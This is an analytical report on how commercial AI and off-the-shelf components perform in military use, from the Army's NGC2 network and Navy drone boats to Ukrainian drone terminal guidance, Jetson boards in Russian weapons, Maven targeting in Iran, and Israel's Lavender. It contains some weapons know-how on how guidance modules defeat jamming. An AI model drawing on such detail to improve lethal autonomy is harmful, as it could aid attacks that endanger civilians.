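The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a network that combines data on troops, targets, artillery and supplies. A team led by Anduril won a $99.6 million prototype contract in July 2025 (Terrill, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, 2026). The network relies on Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry, a data platform that businesses also use (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

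On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication prototype, called it "very high risk" in an internal memorandum. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran applications from other companies that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment, many of which may have been harmless (BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025)). Business data platforms usually offer access controls and activity logs, so the prototype probably lacked them because of the way the team assembled it.

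Anduril replied that the memorandum was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memorandum was part of a process that helped the Army find and reduce such risks. Most of the problems took days or weeks to solve, he said, though one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary on a news aggregator. These assurances come from the companies and from the Army, which was buying the network, so none is independent.

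The security review was the safety layer that worked. Chiulli found the gaps before the Army tried the network with a whole division, when they were still fairly cheap to fix. Four months later, Hegseth listed such authorisations among the "blockers" in his AI memorandum. This review took place within about two months of the contract award and seems to have led to quick repairs, though reviews can take too long.

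Congress was more cautious than the Army. The defence bill under discussion in December 2025 would have held back half of NGC2's development money until the Army reported on its plans, according to The Washington Times (2025). In April and May 2026, Army specialists tested the network against simulated jamming and poor connections (U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*).

### Overheating in the Mojave Desert

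In July 2026 the Army took NGC2 to Fort Irwin, California, for a ten-day exercise with about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies. The temperature had reached 106 °F (41 °C) just before the exercise began. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that month that officials expected the heat to strain electronics and wanted to see how the prototype performed before they awarded further contracts.

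NGC2 sends some of its data through Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet service. Some terminals overheated and carried less data, so soldiers cooled the antennas with wet T-shirts. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told reporters that "commercial-first" technology is not necessarily built for such conditions, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The organisers had deliberately left the soldiers without contractors on hand, so that they would have to solve problems themselves, as they would in a war (Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026)).

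A safety layer may have caused the slowdown. SpaceX says that one class of its terminals reduces its output above a certain temperature to protect the electronics, and shuts down only if it gets hotter still. It is not known which model the Army used, but if its terminals worked the same way, the safeguard protected the antenna by slowing the data that soldiers needed. That is sensible for civilian use, but a commander under attack might prefer to risk damaging the antenna.

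Some drones' batteries ran down sooner than the makers' descriptions suggested, hills and interference cut radio links, and soldiers still had to supervise supposedly autonomous flights, according to Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish article that draws on The Wall Street Journal. Ellis thought the shared picture of where soldiers and the suspected enemy were worked best, which helped units fire and move faster (Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026)). He called the system "functional but not optimized".

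The Army declared the exercise a success and began expanding NGC2 to more units, though officials said some parts might not go forward (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, III Armored Corps was receiving a basic version (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand the data layer, beginning with I Corps, which covers the Pacific (The Vanguard USA, *Anduril wins up to $1.8B Army deal*). The contract is for software, so it does not settle whether the Army will replace the terminals or only shade them.

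### Drone boats and Anduril's test failures

The US Navy wants swarms of drone speedboats that can operate without direct human command and cost up to a few million dollars each. In its 2025 tests of boats from Saronic and BlackSea, software glitches led to a collision between drones and capsized a support boat, throwing its captain into the water. This account comes from OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary of press reports. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract with the autonomy software supplier L3Harris, according to a Reuters article in Taiwan News.

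In a separate exercise in May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically went idle, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. The idling, which looks like a fallback mode, prevented the boats from speeding off out of control but left them adrift in the path of other vessels.

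Navy personnel wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, according to The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025, quoted in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*). The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Other Anduril products failed in tests that year. A mechanical fault damaged the engine of an unmanned fighter jet before a planned flight in August. The same month an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres, and in November two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests (The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*). Anduril answered in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot", and said it learns through failures in testing.

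That is a good reason to test early and often, and a company that reported no failures would probably not be testing hard enough. But it is a better defence of the damaged engine than of the boats. An engine that breaks before a test flight costs the company money, whereas the boats failed in a Navy exercise with sailors and other vessels nearby. If the Navy personnel were right, the company had also given its customer a false idea of what the boats could do, which matters because a customer who expects a prototype to fail can keep other ships away from it.

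These failures are weak evidence about COTS products, because Anduril makes its drones and Lattice mainly for armed forces and security agencies.

### Where the faults came from

| Case | Main source of the fault | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| USS Yorktown | Integration (no input check), with the operating system's share in dispute | At sea, after testers had endorsed the system |
| Headset | A commercial product adapted for combat | Before fielding, but after the Army had bought nearly 10,000 |
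| NGC2 security | Integration, and applications that nobody had vetted | In a prototype, before the division-scale tests |
| Starlink terminals | A commercial component | In a trial, before most units had the network |
| Drone boats | Software, though it is unclear whose | In trials |

Only the overheating clearly began in a commercial component, which may have been unmodified. Even that is arguable, because the Mojave's heat was predictable and an integrator could have added a sunshade. Integration was the main problem on the Yorktown and in the NGC2 prototype. The headset's problems came from both Microsoft's design, which was a poor starting point for a combat goggle, and the Army's decision to buy it without a standard for rejecting it.

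In four of the five cases, the military found the fault before the equipment entered general service. The Yorktown is the exception, because the Navy was trying out its new system on a working cruiser. But finding a fault early didn't always save money, as the warehouse full of headsets shows.

These five cases can't give a failure rate, because reporters write about problems, such as a wet T-shirt on an antenna, rather than equipment that works. Most of the more than 90 technologies at Fort Irwin got no such attention. Companies have the opposite bias, since they choose which results to publish. Anduril, for example, says that NGC2 cut the time needed to fire artillery by 90 percent.

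Custom-built weapons fail too, sometimes with worse results. The Patriot battery whose failure led to deaths at Dhahran in 1991 used software written for the Army. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second. Binary cannot represent a tenth exactly, so the computer stored a value too small by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours without a restart, these errors had added up to a third of a second. The incoming missile travelled more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. As on the Yorktown, a small arithmetic fault disabled the whole system, but here no commercial operating system was involved.

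The headset comparison favours custom equipment, because soldiers shot better with the military equipment they already had. However, that equipment was mature, and a new custom system might not have done as well. GAO estimates that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. At that pace, a custom network ordered in 2025 instead of NGC2 would reach soldiers in about 2037. It might have access controls from the first day, but soldiers would have to use the old network until it arrived.

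## Use in war: commercial AI components in Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Iran

The strongest evidence in favour of commercial AI parts comes from Ukraine, where guidance modules that cost $50 to $100 let small drones finish an attack after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers and manufacturers report that the modules multiply hit rates several times, but nobody has published a count of how often guided drones hit the wrong target. There is less evidence on the software that helps staff choose targets, which the United States has used in Iran and Israel has used in Gaza, because both governments keep the details secret.

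### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The operator wears goggles that show the view from the drone's front camera and flies the drone into the target, where a charge of up to 1.5 kg explodes. The radio link tends to fail as the drone nears its target, because hills and buildings block the signal during the descent and Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, which makes a moving truck hard to hit.

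A guidance module takes over for this last stretch. It has a small camera and a computer board, mounted alongside the drone's existing electronics. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot finds a truck in the enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch, and a red square closes around it. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the outline. A drone that locks on from outside the jammer's radius no longer needs the radio once inside. At 100 km/h, it crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds.

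Another widely used system, VGI-9, also deals with jamming earlier in the flight. When the signal weakens, the pilot switches on a fallback mode that continues the mission by holding the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.

Developers keep the price down by starting from public computer-vision software and training small models on small sets of pictures. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping the MilTech War* that engineers have to tune each module to a particular type of drone and that soldiers cannot swap modules in the field. One company, ZIR System, told CSIS that fitting its kit to a new drone takes several weeks to a month.

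Kostiuk and colleagues also separate basic modules from more advanced ones. A basic module follows a patch of contrast in the picture and needs no training. It cannot tell a truck from a tractor, so the pilot has to identify the target. Its main fault is losing the target or slipping onto something beside it. An advanced module has a trained detector that sorts objects into types, which helps it stay locked on when smoke or trees get in the way, but the detector can also misidentify objects.

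### Hit rates with and without guidance

Guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to CSIS, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but some of them sell the modules, and CSIS did not count any flights itself. An attack counts as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable" distance of the aiming point, so a successful attack might disable a tank without destroying it.

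How much guidance improves the hit rate depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that cheap FPV drones typically succeed in 10 to 15 percent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 percent. Guidance would raise the hit rate to between 1.4 and 2.7 times that of highly skilled pilots. It would help beginners far more, and they can learn to use it in a day or less.

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025 and recorded the results of its sorties. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports these results. The figures include nothing about AI guidance. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

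| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from other drones | At least 3% |
| Everything else, such as misses, crashes and flat batteries | About 10% |

The table allows a rough estimate of how much a guidance module could have helped this crew. Of every 100 sorties, 69 escaped enemy jamming, and 43 of those (62 percent) succeeded. If a module had made enemy jamming harmless, the crew's overall success rate might therefore have risen from 43 to about 62 percent. This estimate is generous in one respect, because jamming can bring a drone down before the pilot has seen a target to lock onto. To reach the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS reports, the module would also have had to prevent many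 of the crashes and misses. That is possible, since it is designed to steer accurately, but even then the crew's hit rate would have less than doubled.

A guidance module cannot fix a charge that fails to explode, or the faults that a quarter of the drones had before take-off, usually in the radio receiver or video transmitter. Jajcay blames cheap off-the-shelf parts from dubious suppliers and assembly lines that follow different procedures. Better quality control would solve much of this without AI.

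Some soldiers doubt the developers' figures. The commander of a National Guard drone unit, who gave his name as Michael, told reporters that his unit had tried guidance a couple of times with inconclusive results (Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025)). It locked on only if the target stood out clearly from its background. The developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate, which he thought a skilled pilot with well-adjusted equipment could match. CSIS heard a much lower estimate for skilled pilots, so the people who fly these drones disagree even about the hit rate without guidance.

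Other differences between flights could also explain part of the improvement. A unit with scarce guided drones might save them for clear days, tanks in open fields, its best pilots, or areas where jamming is lightest. A fair test would assign guided and unguided drones to the same crews at random and count every launch. About 105 sorties of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish a 62 percent hit rate from a 43 percent one. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes an estimate that Ukraine was using roughly 10,000 drones a month, so the test would use a small share of them.

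Hit rates from 2025 also go out of date quickly, because each side adapts to the other. Ordinary and infrared cameras work less well in fog, rain and snow. Jajcay notes that it is dark for 14 hours a day in the Ukrainian winter, and a drone with night vision cost twice as much as the basic model. Both armies also use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys. CSIS describes AI detectors as a way to identify decoys but also lists decoys among the things that confuse the detectors, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models.

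### Compared with military designs

Weapons built to military requirements have not always done better against jamming. Experts interviewed by Kostiuk and colleagues said that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Excalibur relies on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam from a distance. Guidance by a camera pointed at the target avoids that problem, whether the camera is commercial or military.

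The American drone maker Skydio built its older X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming in Iraq and Afghanistan. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, so it lost contact in Ukraine, which damaged Skydio's reputation there. Skydio designed the next model, the X10D, mainly for businesses and public-safety agencies. It can resist jamming and navigate without GPS, and its target-recognition software developed from a feature that followed athletes. Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

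This history comes from Skydio, and the X10D had other advantages. It is newer, and Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times while improving it. Even so, the drone the military got from a specification written for an earlier war was worse than the one the civilian market later produced.

### Drones that find their own targets

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about half a percent of its total. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that the guidance spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to fixed-wing drones with a range of around 150 miles in 2026. He argues that this largely solved the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay.

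An FPV pilot picks a particular truck and hands over to the AI for the last few seconds, but with longer-range drones the AI also chooses the target. Ukrainian crews can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, and AI then directs them onto Russian military targets as it finds them, according to a weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). The developers trained the AI on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

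These drones have struck supply convoys on the roads to Crimea since the spring of 2026. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz counts greater autonomy, along with longer range and Ukraine's success in the Black Sea, among the reasons Russia lost its recent gains. This suggests that the new drones hit enough real targets to matter, but it doesn't establish their hit rate, because an army can close a road even if only 30 percent of its drones hit, as long as it launches enough of them.

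Ukraine may hold better data than it has published. Its drone units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on new equipment, and the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called the results the country's first verified battlefield data, according to DroneXL (2026). Calculating a hit rate also requires the number of launches, and calculating a rate of wrong strikes would require someone to establish what was inside each burnt-out vehicle. Ukraine flies enough drones in a few days to provide the 2,995 trials needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, but nobody can inspect most of the places where they land.

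### Commercial AI boards in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators have found NVIDIA's Jetson modules in several Russian weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security described one in the Lancet-3, where it lets the drone seek and track particular objects. The V2U carries a newer version, the Jetson Orin, as did a Shahed long-range attack drone with an infrared camera that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025 (Khrystoforov, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, 2025). In August 2026 Ukraine's defence intelligence service announced that it had also found a Jetson in a new missile, the Monokhrom (ArmyInform, *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile*, 2026).

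NVIDIA has left the Russian market and American rules forbid exporting its boards there, but the boards still arrive, partly because they are commercial off-the-shelf products. Thousands of shops and students buy them, so they are much harder for a government to track than a few hundred military guidance computers. According to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*, the module in Russia's V2U attack drone costs $249, is meant for developers and students, and reached the drone inside a Chinese minicomputer.

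Sanctions may still raise Russia's costs or limit how many weapons it can build. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia has been unable to fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). If so, a tighter embargo could hurt Russia. Ukraine also depends on foreign parts, and China has banned the sale of important drone and electronic parts to it. An army that builds its weapons from foreign civilian products can lose its supply for political reasons.

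The teardowns provide much weaker evidence about reliability, because investigators mostly study weapons that crashed, failed to explode or were shot down. A weapon that hits its target leaves little to examine. Russian designers have kept choosing the Jetson for new weapons after using it in combat, and Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a summary of a later report by Bondar, reports that Russia tests available AI tools in battle and then scales up what works. This is some evidence that the board is good enough, but it could also mean that the designers had no alternative.

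The presence of a computing board does not prove that a weapon chooses its own targets. The Jetson can process video for navigation alone, and TechRadar notes that no one has independently confirmed that the V2U is an AI weapon. The Institute for the Study of War reports that another Russian drone, the Tyuvik, homes in on targets by itself, but only after an operator has chosen them, according to its developers. The intelligence service publishes these findings to win support for sanctions, which is another reason to want outside confirmation of what the software does.

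### Maven in Venezuela and Iran

The United States has used commercial AI at the planning end of the targeting chain, where staff choose what to strike. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, reports indicated that planners had used Anthropic's tools, including Claude (Defense One (2026)). The reports do not establish what Claude contributed. The operation's success does not show that Claude helped, because a good plan could have worked despite a poor summary, and staff might have reached the same plan without Claude.

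There is more information about Iran, where the air campaign began on 28 February 2026, a day after the federal ban on Anthropic's products. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. According to newspaper accounts summarised by The Decoder, Claude was part of Maven, and the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One cautions against treating Claude as the whole of Maven. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points out that it is unclear exactly how Maven supported targeting in Iran.

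American forces struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, including 1,000 on the first day, according to military figures that Vision of Humanity quotes. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but staff may have spent much longer on each, since many teams can work at once and armies usually prepare opening strikes in advance. At this scale, even an error rate of one in 200 would mean 65 wrong targets in 13,000. The military has published no error rate for the war, and Maven's earlier accuracy trial measured only how well it recognised objects in images, which is one part of choosing a target.

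### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it killed at least 175 people, many of them children, while GZERO Media reports at least 168 deaths. Officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The military had reportedly meant to hit a nearby Revolutionary Guards naval base, and outdated intelligence was the likely cause.

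AI's role in the strike remains an allegation. Week in Worcester, a local American news site, blamed the "deployment of AI" and quoted a Pentagon logistics programmer on the growing use of a system based on Claude. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes that account as inaccurate about Claude's role. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to say whether AI was involved. Democrats in Congress asked for an inquiry into whether staff had used Maven for the strike.

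Outdated intelligence fits several explanations. Planners might have taken the target from an old list without using AI. Maven might have displayed an old record correctly without anyone checking its date. Or a language model might have summarised the record and left out a warning that it was old. Commercial AI would have caused the mistake only in the third case, though a better platform might have caught it in the second. A rule that blocks a strike until someone has compared the record with a recent satellite image would help in all three cases. This safety layer is simple, but it takes staff time for every target, and there were 1,000 targets on the first day.

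### Israel's own systems and its commercial services

Israel's best-known targeting systems are custom products of its own military. One of them, Lavender, scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to a militant group and marked as many as 37,000, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported in April 2024. Its main sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said that a sample check had found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. If the sample was representative, as many as 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. The officers' account is evidence about hasty human checks rather than about commercial products.

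Commercial services do supporting work, such as storing, transcribing and translating intercepted messages. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. An intelligence officer told the agency about a near miss in which a machine translation confused the grip of a rocket launcher with a payment, because Arabic uses the same word for both. The first person to check the translation did not notice the error. This is a single anonymous account, but it shows how an error in an ordinary office tool could put a person on a target list even if the targeting system worked correctly.

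Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers do on their own servers, which weakens that finding. No public investigation has established that a commercial AI service caused a particular wrongful strike in Gaza. In September Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Such cutoffs make commercial services less reliable for military customers, a problem the Pentagon raised in its dispute with Anthropic.

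### When failure is harmless and when it is not

A weapon that fails more often than it works can still be a sensible purchase. Jajcay's sorties cost about $500 each and succeeded 43 percent of the time, so each hit cost about $1,200. A custom missile that cost $100,000 and hit 90 percent of the time would cost about $111,000 per hit. The army can afford to lose most of its drones as long as the lost drones crash harmlessly.

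Even by this standard, FPV drones are not always the best choice. Most of Jajcay's targets had already been hit by another weapon, and a mortar shell costs less than $100. He advises NATO armies to buy mortars, and purpose-built loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area for a target) for the rare jobs that need precision. He wrote before AI guidance was common, which weakens his case against the drones, though the low price of mortar shells still supports it. About one drone sortie in ten also leaves an unexploded charge at the target, which can do harm later.

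Wrong targets change the arithmetic. Let *c* be the cost of a sortie, *p* the chance of hitting the intended target, *w* the chance of hitting a wrong one, and *H* the harm that a wrong strike does. The cost per intended hit is then

(*c* + *wH*) / *p*

Suppose a runtime monitor adds $100 to the cost of a guided drone and prevents nine in ten wrong strikes, but also calls off some good attacks. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the $1 million value for the harm.

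| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a sortie | $600 | $700 |
| Hits the intended target | 75% | 60% |
| Hits a wrong target | 1% | 0.1% |
| Cost per intended hit, ignoring wrong strikes | $800 | $1,170 |
| Cost per intended hit, counting wrong strikes | $14,130 | $2,830 |

The monitor is worth its cost once a wrong strike does more than about $31,000 of harm, though a buyer who counts only hits would see it as a waste of money. Putting a price on a death is crude, and the laws of war forbid attacking civilians whether or not an army can afford it. But the monitor is still worth its cost at almost any price anyone would defend.

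A drone without onboard guidance usually crashes when jamming cuts its link, so jamming used to stop mistaken attacks as well as correct ones. A guided drone continues to whatever it has locked onto, so an error that would have ended in a harmless crash can now end in a strike on the wrong target. The danger is limited with an FPV drone, because the pilot has just looked at the target and only seconds remain before impact. A drone that searches a road for targets on its own may be out of contact for much longer. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a system error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops, and he therefore expected operators to remain necessary.

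ZIR's software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, which could help a drone avoid or attack those civilian vehicles, depending on how the crew sets it up. Soldiers and families both travel in vans on supply roads, so a detector could label every van correctly and still guide a drone into one carrying civilians. Limits on where and when drones may search would reduce that risk but would also let some military vans through.

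Whether units accept fewer hits in order to use the monitor depends partly on how commanders reward them. In the example, the drone scores 60 hits over 100 flights with the monitor and 75 without it. Ukraine's points scheme awards points for confirmed strikes, so a unit would earn more by leaving the monitor off unless the scheme also deducts points for wrong strikes.
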